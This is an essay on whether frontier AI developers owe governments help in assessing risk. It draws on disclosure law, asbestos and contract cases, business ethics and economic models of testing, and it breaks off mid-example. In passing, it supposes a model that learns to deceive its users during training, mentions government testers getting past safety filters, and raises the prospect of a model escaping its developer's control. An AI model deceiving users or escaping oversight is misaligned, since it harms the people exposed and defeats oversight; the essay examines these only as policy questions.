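# Do private developers of general-purpose technologies owe governments cooperation in assessing risk?

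## The question and the terms it needs

Governments often judge the dangers of new technologies, and for many products they can gather the evidence themselves. The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, for example, crash-tests cars with dummies and publishes the results. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026) compares this practice with the testing of artificial intelligence (AI). AI testing is very different because a government that buys access to a model gets the version the company chose to sell, without the record of how the company made it.

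Much of that record stays inside the company. According to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the science that more than 100 experts helped to prepare, developers know which data went into training, what safety problems came up along the way, and how the model did on the company's own tests, while outsiders mostly do not. Economists call it an information asymmetry when one party knows more than another about something that matters to both. Closing the gap by building the model again would be very expensive, since training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Bengio and colleagues estimate that this cost has grown about 3.5-fold each year since 2020.

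A developer's superior knowledge is what it knows that a government cannot readily find out for itself. A released model's score on a public exam does not count, because anyone with access to the model can give it the exam. But suppose engineers noticed halfway through training that a model tended to deceive its users, and trained the tendency away. The finished model might show no trace of it, and a government would learn of it only if the company told someone.

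The law has long required some industries to help governments assess risk. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, point out that nuclear facilities in the United States have government inspectors on site, and that drug companies must hand over trial plans and results before and during testing. They find that AI companies take on most of their obligations only when they release a system to outsiders. A duty to cooperate would be a moral or legal obligation to help a government assess the risks of one's technology. It is an open question whether private developers of AI, or of other technologies with a similar reach, have such a duty.

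### General-purpose technologies and their risks

Economics has a standard definition of the "similar reach". *General Purpose Technologies "Engines of Growth?"* (Bresnahan and Trajtenberg, 1992; published in the *Journal of Econometrics* in 1995) gives three features of a general-purpose technology: it spreads to most sectors of the economy, keeps improving, and prompts further inventions in the sectors that adopt it.

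Baily, Byrne and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI at the Crossroads*, explain the idea by contrasting the light bulb with the electric dynamo. The light bulb made nearly all indoor work easier, but the gain stopped growing once every workplace had one. The dynamo let factory owners drop the belts that had carried power from a central engine and rearrange their buildings, which brought further gains. Their list of examples, adapted from earlier work, runs from the domestication of plants to the internet. It includes steam, electricity and the computer, but not nuclear energy, which began in government laboratories and serves as the contrasting case. They argue that generative AI (systems that produce text, images, code and the like) has all three features. In 2025 they left open how much it would add to productivity, and one survey they cite found that over 80% of the firms using it saw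 no tangible effect on earnings.

Wide use of a technology helps growth but makes its dangers harder to estimate. If a program does a single job, such as ranking job applicants, an evaluator can test it on old applications with known outcomes and count the errors. A second evaluator with the same data should get the same count. Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2026), in *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation*, argue that this method fails for a general-purpose model because the model has no single task to check it against. The same model can put unsuitable material in a children's story, invented facts in a legal document and security holes in computer code. Testers therefore measure broad abilities such as reasoning instead, but Wang and colleagues consider the link between those abilities and performance on real tasks to be "often quite tenuous". Customers also alter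 the model after the sale, by giving it new instructions or training it further on their own data.

If a government instead reviewed the applications one by one, it would never finish. Bengio and colleagues note that neither developers nor regulators can easily follow the full range of uses a model supports. Separate reviews could also miss a shared cause, because a single fault in a widely used model can appear in every product built on it. Reviewers of a hospital's software and a bank's software might each treat such a fault as a local defect.

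Wang and colleagues nevertheless want regulators to focus on uses and their consequences, and to leave the model alone in most cases. If they are right, it is often better to question the hospital or bank using the model than the developer, who may not know what its customers are doing. This is a serious objection to placing a duty on developers, and it seems correct for many harms. Whether a hiring process discriminates, for example, depends a good deal on how the employer runs it. The objection is weaker where the danger lies in what the model can do in anyone's hands, such as helping with a cyberattack or a biological weapon. Wang and colleagues accept rules aimed at the technology itself as a last resort, provided that rules about use are impractical, the risk is severe, plausible and attributable to the technology, and the rule's benefits outweigh its harms. The case for seeking the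 developer's cooperation is therefore strongest for a fairly short list of severe harms.

Risk assessment means estimating what harm a technology could do, how likely that harm is and how severe it would be. For a model with some knowledge of biology, an assessor would have to determine whether its advice on growing a pathogen is correct, how many people might try to act on it, and how many others would fall ill if one of them succeeded. A developer's test results mainly help answer the first question. This definition excludes deciding whether a risk is acceptable, so a company could owe a government help with the estimate without owing obedience to whatever the government concludes from it. Bengio and colleagues use a slightly wider definition, which counts comparison with set criteria as part of evaluating a risk. They also observe that no established mechanism exists for checking developers'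 own decisions about acceptable risk before release.

### The companies and the government testers

A frontier AI developer is a company that trains some of the most capable AI models in existence, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind. These companies also use their own models, which is called internal deployment. This use often begins before a public release and sometimes happens without one.

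Researchers disagree about what counts as internal deployment. Kwon and Casper count a system as internally deployed when it is available only within the organisation that developed it. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, count any model that performs privileged tasks inside the company, such as AI research or the upkeep of its core infrastructure, even if customers can use the same model. The second definition suits a discussion of risk better, because releasing a model does not remove the risks of using it to train its successor. The period before release matters too, because outsiders can then see only what the company shows them. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) lists recent Anthropic and OpenAI models that the companies appear to have used in-house before releasing them.

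In the United States, a small unit of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tests AI models for the government. It started as the US AI Safety Institute. NIST (2025) reported Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's plan to turn it into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and in the autumn of 2026 it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The latest name follows an executive order that replaced "AI" with "super intelligence" in federal use. *'We are getting a lot of pressure from the administrator himself'* (Dinner, 2026) covers the order's effects on NASA. The testing agreements and evaluations that the unit published earlier in 2026 bear the name CAISI.

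According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, CAISSI makes voluntary agreements with developers and leads unclassified evaluations of abilities that may threaten national security, with a focus on cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. It is also charged with protecting American technology from burdensome foreign regulation, so one office both examines the industry's products and defends them abroad. Its budget is $10 million a year. ABC News reported in November 2026 that CAISSI had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research, and that two former officials described a recent request for its staff to report informally to a White House office. A month earlier, CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* had relayed a report that three of CAISSI's senior officials would move there. A company might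 reasonably feel differently about opening its files to a standards institute than to a president's advisers, so anyone arguing for cooperation with "the government" has to specify which they mean.

Britain's counterpart, the AI Security Institute, is about eight times as well funded, with £66 million a year. It is a research organisation within the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology and has more than 100 technical staff. It tests leading models before and after release and shares what it learns with British policymakers and allied governments. The government changed its name from the AI Safety Institute in February 2025 to mark a stronger focus on security, according to techUK's *The UK's AI Security Institute's Research Agenda* (2025). The institute gets access to unreleased models by working closely with the companies, which also give it a privileged view of how they develop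 them.

### Five levels of cooperation

"Cooperation" covers requests of very different weight. In rough order of what they cost the company, they are:

1. Answering questions. Anthropic responded to written and spoken questions about the risks of its models from METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI; a government could put the same questions.
2. Reporting what is already known. Under California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier AI, developers submit quarterly summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use.
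3. Giving access for tests. Developers frequently supply CAISI with models whose safeguards they have reduced or removed.
4. Producing new evidence. A developer runs fresh tests on its in-house models every 90 days because a regulator wants the scores.
5. Delaying release. A developer holds back a finished model for some weeks until government testers are done with it.

The first example comes from Charnock and colleagues. It shows that the levels can overlap in practice, because Anthropic also gave METR existing internal documents, which belongs to level 2. The third comes from NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, a May 2026 announcement that reported more than 40 completed evaluations, some on models still unreleased. Such access is pre-release access if the government gets it before customers can use the model.

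The burdens on a company differ in kind as well as in size. At the lower levels it spends staff time and gives up some secrecy, which can be worth a great deal. Charnock and colleagues warn that figures on how a developer divides its computing power could reveal its research strategy, or tell competitors about a new training run well before release. Some of this may be a trade secret, commercially valuable information that the law protects as long as its owner keeps it confidential. At level 4 the company also pays for the work itself. The more demanding tests need a lot of computing power and are hard to run reliably, so Charnock and colleagues suggest reporting scores only at major updates or every 90 days, whichever comes sooner. At level 5 the company puts its sales at risk. Bengio and colleagues note that a firm that delays a model for more testing may lose market share to less cautious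 competitors.

So the order is only approximate. Answering one well-aimed question about a training method could burden a developer more than hosting a week of outside testing, and some cooperation helps developers at least as much as it burdens them. When Anthropic and OpenAI let British and American government testers work on unreleased versions of their safety filters, the testers found ways around them, and the companies used the findings to strengthen their safeguards. Still, the levels differ enough that an argument that succeeds at one may fail at the next. The step from level 2 to level 4 needs particular care, because a duty to report what one knows requires nothing of a company that never ran the test.

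### Four meanings of "duty"

Suppose CAISI asks a developer for a model to test and the developer refuses. Whether the developer has failed in a duty depends on what "duty" means.

A developer that refuses a government's request may have had a moral obligation to agree, in which case people can rightly blame it whatever the law says. A legal obligation, by contrast, requires a law that covers the request and an authority that can enforce it. Kwon and Casper read SB 53 as requiring confidential summaries of risk but not the underlying test data. A developer could therefore comply fully and still withhold most of what an assessor would want to see.

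The company may also have made a voluntary commitment, which is a public promise that no statute obliges it to make. Much of the American arrangement consists of such promises. Leading developers made them to the Biden administration. In September 2026 President Trump asked for "tremendous self-policing" under a new voluntary pact, and ABC News reported that by November the administration had not explained how it would monitor the companies. The testing framework that followed the June 2026 executive order is also voluntary, and CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the White House had finalised it in August without releasing it.

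Finally, a government can make cooperation a condition of something the company wants. NIST's news list includes an agreement between CAISI and the General Services Administration, which handles federal purchasing, to support the evaluation of AI at the procurement stage. If a government makes testing a condition of sale, a developer can decline the contract and lose the business without breaking any obligation. That freedom matters less when the company cannot do without the benefit, and the condition then begins to work much like a law.

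People who argue about AI policy easily confuse these senses. Several companies have signed testing agreements and so have a promise to keep, but this does not show whether they ought to have made it. The lack of a statute does not settle the moral question either. A law may be missing because nobody thinks the duty exists, or because legislators have not caught up.

The first question to settle is whether developers have any duty to cooperate that does not depend on a promise or a contract, and if so, which of the five levels it reaches. The second is whether the technology's private origin changes that duty. A company that built its technology with investors' money might owe the state less than one that took over the results of a government laboratory, or it might owe just as much, because the same people are exposed to the danger in both cases. The hardest question is how much a company's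 superior knowledge can oblige it to do. If a government needs a fact that only the company has, that seems a fair reason for the company to answer a question about it. It is much less clear that the same need can oblige the company to pay for new research, or to keep a finished product off the market while others study it.

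## Moral arguments: does knowing more create a duty to tell?

The simplest moral case for cooperation rests on the developer's superior knowledge:

1. A government has a duty to assess serious risks to the people it governs.
2. It cannot adequately assess the risks of a frontier AI model without information that only the developer holds.
3. The developer can supply that information at reasonable cost.
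4. So the developer ought to supply it.

The premise about need is weaker than it looks. Wang and colleagues argue that, for many harms, whoever uses a model is a better source of information than its developer. A government can also lack information because it spends too little on finding it. With a larger budget, the US testing centre could find out for itself some of what it now has to ask for. A company might fairly wonder why it should make up for that underfunding. This complaint has some force for tests that anyone could run on a released model, but none for events during training, which a government couldn't discover on its own however much it spent.

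Even if all three premises are true, the conclusion does not follow. Suppose a health ministry has a duty to study an inherited disease, and only one family carries the gene. A blood sample and an afternoon of questions would give the ministry what it needs. It would be good of the family to agree, but many people would think it free to decline. The argument therefore also needs the premise that the only party able to meet such a need ought to meet it if the burden is reasonable. The family's case suggests that this is too strong as a general rule. If it holds for AI developers, it must be because of what they can prevent, what they have caused, what they have said or how they make their money.

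### Grounds for a duty

A developer can have a duty to prevent harm regardless of its past conduct. A hiker who finds a washed-out bridge and can stop the next driver by waving ought to wave, even though she did nothing to the bridge. A developer whose tests show that a model can help someone attack a water supply is in a similar position, and it can alert the right agency with little effort. But the duty weakens as the burden grows. Few people would say the hiker must spend her weekends inspecting other bridges. The ability to prevent harm is a good reason to report a known danger, but a much weaker one to search for unknown dangers.

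The legal scholar Kim Lane Scheppele derives a similar duty from the rules rational people would choose if they did not know their own interest in a case. According to *Uncovering the Secrets of the Common Law*, a review of her work, such rules would protect everyone against catastrophic losses caused by secrets and require disclosure of "deep" secrets, those whose existence the other side does not suspect. The rule on deep secrets matters for AI because a government can ask only about what it already suspects. Scheppele was predicting how judges settle disputes between the parties to a transaction, so her theory does not automatically extend to a company and a state. But people who did not know whether they would own shares in the AI company or be exposed to the danger would presumably want someone to report it.

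A developer also differs from the hiker because it made the dangerous thing. Someone who digs a trench across a footpath owes walkers more than a passer-by who notices it. She has to fence and light it at her own expense. Courts have worked out in some detail what people who create a danger must know. A well-known American example is *Clarence Borel v. Fibreboard Paper Products Corporation* (1973), an asbestos ruling by the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court.

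Clarence Borel worked with insulation from 1936 to 1969. He and his workmates believed that asbestos dust dissolved in the lungs. He developed asbestosis and then cancer, and died before the trial. The manufacturers had never warned insulation workers or tested how their products affected them, and they argued that the danger was not foreseeable until about 1968. The court upheld the verdict against them. It held each manufacturer to the knowledge and skill of an expert who keeps up with the science. It also required manufacturers to test their products, with research in proportion to the danger, and not to rely on others to point out dangers. They had to warn of grave harms even when the probability was small. On this point the judges cited an earlier case in which a vaccine maker had to warn of a one-in-a-million chance of contracting polio.

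This rule removes the advantage of not looking for harm. A 1945 survey found only three cases of asbestosis among insulation workers in navy shipyards and described the work as relatively safe. But 95% of those workers had been in the trade for less than ten years, and the disease generally takes ten to twenty-five years or more to appear. A 1965 study of 1,522 members of an insulation workers' union found signs of asbestosis in almost half. A manufacturer that had tracked the health of the people who used its products might have had such figures much sooner.

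The rule is an incomplete model for AI developers. The manufacturers owed their warnings to users and consumers, because a worker has a right to decide whether to expose himself to a risk. The Fifth Circuit did not discuss a duty to governments. Its rule also concerned products already on sale. In *Catastrophic Liability*, Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) argue that the duty should start earlier for AI, since someone could steal a model, or the model could escape its developer's control, before it has any customers. They also cite a 1932 case in which a court found that running a tugboat without a working radio receiver breached the duty of care. This was common practice, but a radio cost little compared with the cargo lost. By the same reasoning, a developer could not defend its silence merely by showing that its competitors are silent too.

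A promise is the only one of these grounds that gives the government itself a claim. If a company has promised CAISI a model for testing, it owes CAISI the model. That claim covers only what the company promised. A promise of access does not include internal test records, and the company may decline to renew the agreement.

Making a statement can also create an obligation to correct it later, even if nobody made a promise. The Restatement (Second) of Torts, an influential summary of American law, requires a party to a business deal to disclose later information that makes its earlier statements untrue or misleading. Krawiec and Zeiler (2005), in *Common-Law Disclosure Duties and the Sin of Omission*, analysed 466 court decisions from more than two centuries and found courts significantly more likely to require disclosure in such cases. If a developer publishes a safety report stating that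 its model gives attackers no real help, and then learns otherwise, it ought to correct the report, even if it had no obligation to publish one. Public funding might create a further obligation, though only for technologies that received it.

The philosopher Joseph Heath starts instead by asking why companies may pursue profit at all. He answers that under ideal conditions, profit-seeking leads to an efficient result, in which nobody could be better off without someone else being worse off. Those conditions include good information on both sides and no uncompensated harm to outsiders. If they fail, a company can make money without contributing to efficiency, and its profit is no longer justified. Endörfer and Larue (2024), in *What’s the Point of Efficiency?*, sum up the resulting ethics in a motto: "Do not exploit market failures." Rauterberg (2016), in *The Corporation’s Place in Society*,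 explains that managers therefore may not exploit such failures to serve their shareholders. According to the reviewers Mejia and Mass, Heath's 2023 book extends the account from managers to everyone who acts in a market.

Selling a dangerous model can involve two market failures. The buyer may not know what the model can do, and the damage may fall on people who had no part in the sale. Informing the buyer solves only the first problem. A customer who knows that a model can disable a water supply may buy it anyway, or buy it for that reason. Someone has to protect the people outside the sale, and the review of *Morality, Competition, and the Firm* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews describes Heath as calling for both regulation and self-restraint. A natural extension of his view is that a developer exploits a market failure if it sells the model while withholding the facts a regulator would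 need to protect outsiders.

Steinberg (2017), in *The Inapplicability of the Market-Failures Approach in a Non-Ideal World*, objects that real markets are too far from the ideal for the theory's rules to apply. Endörfer and Larue add that companies could not know which of their deals would be efficient, and that even a perfect market permits terrible outcomes, such as an apple grower with no savings starving when her apples go out of fashion. They propose that companies should make mutually beneficial deals, avoid discrimination, and never exploit a market failure that foreseeably causes serious harm. This version suits the present question better than Heath's, because a developer can recognise help with a biological weapon as serious harm without a theory of efficiency. But the rule is still a prohibition, so a company can obey it by not selling.

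### The case for silence

In ordinary commerce, people routinely profit from knowing more than others. The classic American case is *Laidlaw v. Organ*, which the Supreme Court decided in 1817. On the night of 18 February 1815, three men brought news to New Orleans that Britain and the United States had signed a peace treaty. Hector Organ heard it from the brother of one of them. Soon after sunrise, before a handbill announced the treaty at eight, he called on Francis Girault of Laidlaw & Co. to buy 111 hogsheads (large barrels) of tobacco for $7,544.69. Girault asked whether there was any news that might raise the price, and Organ apparently kept silent. The tobacco's value rose by 30 to 50%, and the sellers took it back.

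Chief Justice John Marshall held that Organ had no duty to volunteer the news. He wrote that a contrary rule would be hard to keep within limits where both sides have equal means of finding out. He added that neither side may deceive the other, and ordered a new trial so that a jury could decide whether Organ had done so.

This ruling gives an AI developer weaker support for staying silent than it might expect. Marshall's reasoning assumes that the other side could also have learned the news. Scheppele defends that assumption by arguing that Girault could just as easily have had a well-informed friend. But a government can't obtain the training record of someone else's model through luck or diligence. The order for a new trial also suggests that silence in reply to a direct question may amount to deception, even if nobody had to volunteer the answer. And Organ's own lawyer argued that the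 law should leave his client alone even if he had acted wrongly in conscience, which concedes that the moral question is separate from the legal one.

Kronman (1978), in *Mistake, Disclosure, Information, and the Law of Contracts*, gives an economic defence of silence that is fuller than Marshall's brief opinion. His defence depends on how a person came by the information. As Krawiec and Zeiler explain his terms, people acquire information deliberately if they bear costs they would not have borne without the prospect of getting it. These include the costs of acquiring expertise, such as years spent learning to value antiques. A businessman who overhears a tip on a bus acquires it casually, because he would have taken the bus anyway.

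Suppose a geologist spends $50,000 on surveys, hoping to buy land with copper under it. If she must tell the farmer what she has found, he will ask the full price of a copper mine, and she will lose the $50,000. She will then stop surveying, and copper that she could have found will go undiscovered. Kronman concludes that the law should let people keep quiet about what they found by deliberate effort. Casual discoveries need no such protection, since people would make them anyway. *Mistake in Contract*, a recent restatement, limits the protection to productive information, which roughly means information that adds to wealth rather than moving it from one person to another.

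Organ seems to have acquired his tip casually, which is a problem for the theory. Kronman replies that judges cannot reliably determine how each person learned a fact, so they do better to apply one rule to each kind of information. Market news usually takes effort to gather, so the rule for it protects even a trader who was lucky.

Applied to AI, this reasoning weakens the premise that cooperation is only a small burden. Handing over a file takes little effort, but developers who expect to hand over whatever they discover may do less research, and the knowledge it would have produced is then lost. Judges have tolerated silence even about hidden defects, for other reasons. In *Neil W. Swinton v. Whitinsville Savings Bank*, a Massachusetts case from 1942, a seller had not told the buyer about termites. The court admitted that the buyer's complaint appealed to the moral sense, but thought a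 general duty to speak was too idealistic a standard for human nature.

### Danger and market value

Termites mainly lower the value of a house. Knowledge of danger to life is different, and even writers who were lenient about secrets have treated it that way. Cicero imagined a merchant who brings corn to Rhodes during a scarcity, knowing that more ships are close behind. The French jurist Robert Pothier, translated in a note to the US Supreme Court's report of Organ's case, observed that most later writers thought the merchant could fairly sell at the current price without mentioning the other ships. But that secret affected only the price of the corn. Thomas Aquinas, who let sellers conceal some defects in their goods, made an exception for defects that could injure the buyer.

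Economics supports the same exception. Krawiec and Zeiler accept that it can be efficient to leave an economic loss where it falls, but hold that this argument does not generally extend to preventing bodily injury or damage to property. The geologist who keeps her secret still uses her knowledge when she buys the land and digs, whereas a developer that keeps a danger secret and sells the model anyway does nothing with its knowledge that helps anyone else. Its extra profit comes from customers who would have stayed away had they known, or at the expense of strangers who bear the damage, so there is no reason to reward its silence.

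Kronman's distinction even gives a perverse result if applied case by case. A careful developer that pays a team to look for dangerous abilities acquires its knowledge deliberately and could keep it secret, but a careless one that stumbles on the same ability while fixing a fault would have to disclose it. A blanket rule would treat both developers alike, but someone would still have to choose the rule, and one that allowed silence about all safety testing would defeat the purpose of the tests.

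His concern about incentives still applies in another form. A company that must report every bad result to the government may prefer not to run the test, a problem economists have modelled in detail. One remedy is the asbestos rule, which requires testing in proportion to the danger, so a company gains nothing by staying ignorant. Another is to reward companies for reporting what they find. *Disclosure*, a handbook chapter on contract law, distinguishes duties, which make silence a wrong, from rules that reward speaking without condemning silence. American law caps the liability of nuclear operators, for instance, and Kierans and colleagues think a similar cap could encourage AI developers to document their safety work.

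Kronman's argument also still supports protecting much of what developers know. The methods that make a model cheap to train are valuable because they were hard to find, and a company can usually report a dangerous ability without explaining how to create it. Sometimes an assessor needs the method, perhaps to judge whether a safeguard would survive further training. In that case the developer has a fair claim to strict confidentiality, but not to withhold the method. The geologist loses his profit once the farmer knows about the copper, whereas a developer can tell a discreet agency a great deal and still profit from its methods.

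Court decisions don't fully match either side of this debate. Krawiec and Zeiler found only 12 cases in which the information could have prevented bodily injury. Courts required disclosure in 8 of them, compared with about half of the cases without such information. The sample is too small to prove much, and Krawiec and Zeiler suggest that injured people may mostly sue under other rules, such as product liability. In the full set of cases, courts were more likely to require disclosure when one side had acquired the information casually and the other lacked access to it, but not when only one of these was true.

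*Taking Information Seriously* points out that disclosures can distract people from more important information, a problem separate from incentives. A small agency that has to read a hundred thousand pages of test records could easily miss the one alarming result. A sensible duty would therefore require the developer to identify what matters and explain it, which takes more thought than handing over all the records but reveals less.

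### The government as recipient

Even if a developer owes someone the truth about a danger, it may not owe that truth to a government. The asbestos makers owed their warnings to workers, and an AI company could offer to publish a warning that officials could read along with everyone else. This is an objection to the linking premise, because it traces the obligation to the people at risk rather than to the government's need.

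That seems right about the source of the duty, but publishing is often a poor way to fulfil it. A warning would have been useful to Borel, who testified that he would have left his trade if he had known how dangerous the dust was. But people who drink from a public water supply can do little with the news that a model can attack it, while an attacker can use that news. For such a danger, the company may best protect the people it owes a warning by reporting confidentially to a government agency that can act, which receives the report on their behalf.

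Telling the government may therefore not be enough. The asbestos makers wanted to leave the warnings to the contractors who employed the workers, but the Fifth Circuit held that having an intermediary does not in itself relieve the seller of the duty to warn. The court was prepared to excuse a manufacturer if the intermediary learned of the danger and deliberately ignored it. Even that excuse looks morally doubtful if lives are at stake. A developer that has told an agency and sees nothing happen still has a reason to contact the water companies itself.

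A government may also be a bad agent. It could use a new method of attack against other countries or its own critics, or punish the company for being candid. The US government's actions against Anthropic in 2026 make this a practical worry, whatever the motives behind them. This is an objection to the premise about cost, because the harm a government might do with the information counts just as staff time does. If that harm is large enough, the linking premise also fails, because a company cannot owe people a disclosure that would make them less safe.

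The objection is strongest against giving everything to everyone in government. A developer could give the details of a software flaw only to the people who can repair it, and tell the agency just enough to judge the danger. It could also share material with a technical institute rather than a political office, or insist on written limits on how officials use it. If no part of its own government is trustworthy, the developer may still find an independent evaluator that is.

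A government that blocks a release because the tests went badly is responding to the danger, and a company cannot count that as a reason to hide the results. Retaliation over an unrelated quarrel does real harm to the company, and it can excuse some silence, more easily about minor findings than about grave ones. Distrust does not excuse a false answer, and since any company with something to hide can claim distrust, it should excuse silence only when supported by evidence that would persuade someone with no stake in the matter, such as a record of leaks or reprisals.

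Governments can also fail by being too friendly to firms. *Moving Beyond Market Failure*, a reply to Heath, argues that rent-seeking, in which firms pursue gains through political favour, is often a failure of government rather than of the market. A developer might share its findings privately in the hope of gentle treatment. This is plausible because the US testing centre also defends the industry's products abroad. Regular review by an outside body would help, because someone other than the developer and the agency would see what the agency did with the findings.

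The argument from superior knowledge also refers to a single government, but there are nearly two hundred. A model that can attack a water supply in Texas can attack one in Kenya, and both governments have people to protect. If five governments each wanted three weeks with an unreleased model in turn, the developer would wait fifteen weeks. The total burden could become unreasonable even if each request was reasonable. Some demands may also conflict, as when a company's home government forbids it to share with another government what it has shared with them.

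Which governments have a claim to be told depends partly on the grounds for the duty. If the duty rests on a promise, it is owed only to the governments that received the promise. If it rests on having created a risk, the developer has obligations to everyone exposed, and it is hard to see why the people of its home country should come first. If it rests on the ability to prevent harm, the developer should tell whoever can act. A developer could send a short warning to every government with a use for it, and give full access to a few capable testers who work at the same time and share their conclusions. That would reduce the fifteen weeks to three. A government that would use the warning for an attack loses its claim, just as an untrustworthy home government does. Countries without their own testers would still have to rely on those of other countries, which is unfair, though less so than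 hearing nothing. If a company's own government forbids it to warn another, the law may determine what the company does, but the company still owes something to the people it leaves unwarned.

### A dangerous capability before release

Imagine a developer three weeks from launching a model. Its engineers discover that the model, with its safeguards off, can find and exploit a flaw in control software that many water companies use. It succeeded in two attempts out of ten. Nobody outside the company knows. The grounds support different amounts of cooperation:

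| Ground | Answering questions | Reporting what is known | Giving access for tests | Producing new evidence | Delaying release |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ability to prevent harm | Yes | Yes | Yes, if outsiders could learn more | Only if cheap | Briefly, if others can use the time |
| Having created the risk | Yes | Yes | Yes, if serious doubt remains | Yes, in proportion to the danger | Yes, until safeguards are adequate |
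| A promise | If promised | If promised, or to correct an earlier statement | If promised | If promised | If promised |
| Heath's account | Yes, truthfully | Yes, if the company means to sell | Probably, if a regulator needs it to protect outsiders | Weakly | Yes, while selling would exploit the failure |

If an official asks whether the model can attack infrastructure, the company should say yes. But the official may never think to ask about water systems, so the company should also report the result unprompted, to the agency and to the maker of the control software. The report can leave out how the company trained the model, but Kronman's argument gives no reason to withhold anything else.

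Access is somewhat harder to justify, because it takes staff time and requires the company to give up some secrecy. There is a good reason for it here, because neither the company's engineers nor government testers can estimate the danger well alone. The engineers know the model, while the testers may know how real attackers work and which water companies still run the faulty software. The case for access would be much weaker if the fault were already fully understood and repaired.

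New evidence would also help, since two successes in ten attempts are compatible, at the usual 95% confidence level, with a true success rate anywhere from about 3% to 56%. With 40 successes in 200 attempts, the range would shrink to roughly 15% to 26%. Suppose the extra tests cost $2 million and a successful attack would do $5 billion of damage. If the tests have a one in 1,000 chance of leading someone to prevent the attack, they save $5 million on average, which is more than they cost. At one in 10,000 they save only $500,000, so they are not worth running if these are the only costs and benefits counted. A bystander would have no duty to pay for the tests in either case, but the developer created the risk, so it should pay for them at the higher probability.

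Delay is the most expensive step. If each week costs the company $20 million in lost sales, then by the same calculation a two-week delay is worthwhile only if it has at least a one in 125 chance of preventing the attack. The delay could easily pass that test if the water companies need two weeks to install a repair. It would fail if the model only waited in a queue at an understaffed agency, and the company should then wait only if it had promised to. The developer owes the delay to the people who drink the water, so its length should depend on what someone can do in that time to make them safer.

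## Economic models of testing and disclosure

The company in the water-supply example had already run the test that revealed the danger. But whether a company runs such a test depends partly on what it thinks it will have to do with the result. Economists have studied this choice since the early 1980s, mostly with models of a seller and a buyer. They started from the hopeful finding that, under certain conditions, a firm reveals everything it knows even though no law requires it to.

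### Why silence can give a firm away

*The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) explains the result with boxes of apples. A box holds up to 100 apples. The seller knows how many are inside, and the buyer knows that he knows. The seller may keep quiet or speak vaguely, but he can't lie, because anyone can count the apples after the sale. Suppose he says there are at least six. If there were more, he could have said so and charged a higher price, so the buyer concludes there are exactly six. If he says nothing, she concludes the box is empty.

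Economists call this process unravelling. Sellers with full boxes label them because they lose the most if buyers lump them in with everyone else. The remaining sellers are then a worse group, so the best of them now have a reason to label their boxes too, and this continues until only the empty boxes are unlabelled. Grossman focused mainly on a monopolist with a new product and showed that the result holds even without competitors, so it could apply to a developer whose model nobody else can match.

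Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reached the same conclusion for what he called games of persuasion. An interested party, such as a salesman or a regulated firm, chooses which data to show a decision-maker, such as a customer or a regulator. The decision-maker assumes that anything missing is very unfavourable, so the interested party does best to show everything. This result holds only if the decision-maker can tell that something is missing.

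Milgrom also considered a buyer who can read only some of the data. The salesman then shows the most favourable pieces. A regulator with time to read only ten of a hundred test results would get the ten best, and could conclude only that the other ninety are no better than the worst of those ten. A small agency should therefore specify which results it wants, perhaps the ten worst, rather than leave the selection to the company.

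### When nobody knows whether the firm has looked

The apple seller always knows what is in the box, but a company that says nothing about the long-term effects of a chemical may never have studied them. In *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, Dye (1985) asked why managers keep quiet about things like earnings forecasts, whose release would move the share price without changing the earnings. One answer is that investors aren't sure the manager has a forecast, so they can't tell a manager who is withholding bad news from one who has no news.

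Polinsky and Shavell (2010), in *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*, apply this idea to dangerous products. In their model, each firm can pay to learn the harm *h* that its product causes. The cost of finding out varies between firms, and consumers can see neither the cost nor whether a firm has paid it. If disclosure is voluntary, the harm that consumers expect from a silent firm is a weighted average:

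E(h | silence) = q × E(h) + (1 − q) × E(h | h ≥ E(h | silence))

Here *q* is the probability that a silent firm never tested its product, and E(h) is the average harm across all products. The last term is the average harm among firms that tested and found results bad enough to withhold. The expected harm given silence appears on both sides because a firm decides whether to disclose by comparing its own result with what consumers would otherwise assume. Consumers assume a silent firm's product is more harmful than average but less harmful than the worst products, so firms that find the worst results stay silent.

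A duty to disclose stops firms from hiding bad test results, but it also makes information less valuable to them. Under a voluntary rule, a firm that tests can withhold a bad result, and a firm that doesn't test comes under suspicion. Both effects encourage testing. Some of the additional tests produce good results, which firms publish and consumers can use. Polinsky and Shavell prove that either rule can be better for society, but find no simple condition that determines which one is.

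In these models, firms also test too little under a duty to disclose, because a firm can't charge customers for the full benefit of knowing more. If demand follows a straight line, the firm gains half of what society gains. If a test's results are worth 10 to society, they are worth 5 to the firm, so it won't run the test at a cost of 7.

Shavell's earlier paper, *Acquisition and Disclosure of Information Prior to Sale* (1994), took a firmer view of sellers. It concluded that mandatory disclosure is desirable for them, and that voluntary disclosure leads people to spend too much on acquiring information. Only buyers may need the freedom to keep silent. Kronman's geologist is a buyer, but an AI developer is a seller, so this conclusion favours a duty to disclose. However, Bar-Gill and Porat (2017), in *Disclosure Rules in Contract Law*, show that it depends on both sides being equally informed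 before anyone investigates. If the seller already knows more, mandatory disclosure no longer produces the best outcome, and voluntary disclosure is sometimes more efficient. A developer's engineers may have used a model for months before its formal safety tests, so AI seems closer to the case of unequal knowledge.

### A worked example

Suppose a product has a 20% chance of being dangerous. Its maker earns 100 if outsiders believe the product is safe, 80 if they know it is untested, and nothing if they know it is dangerous. A test costs 10 and is always accurate.

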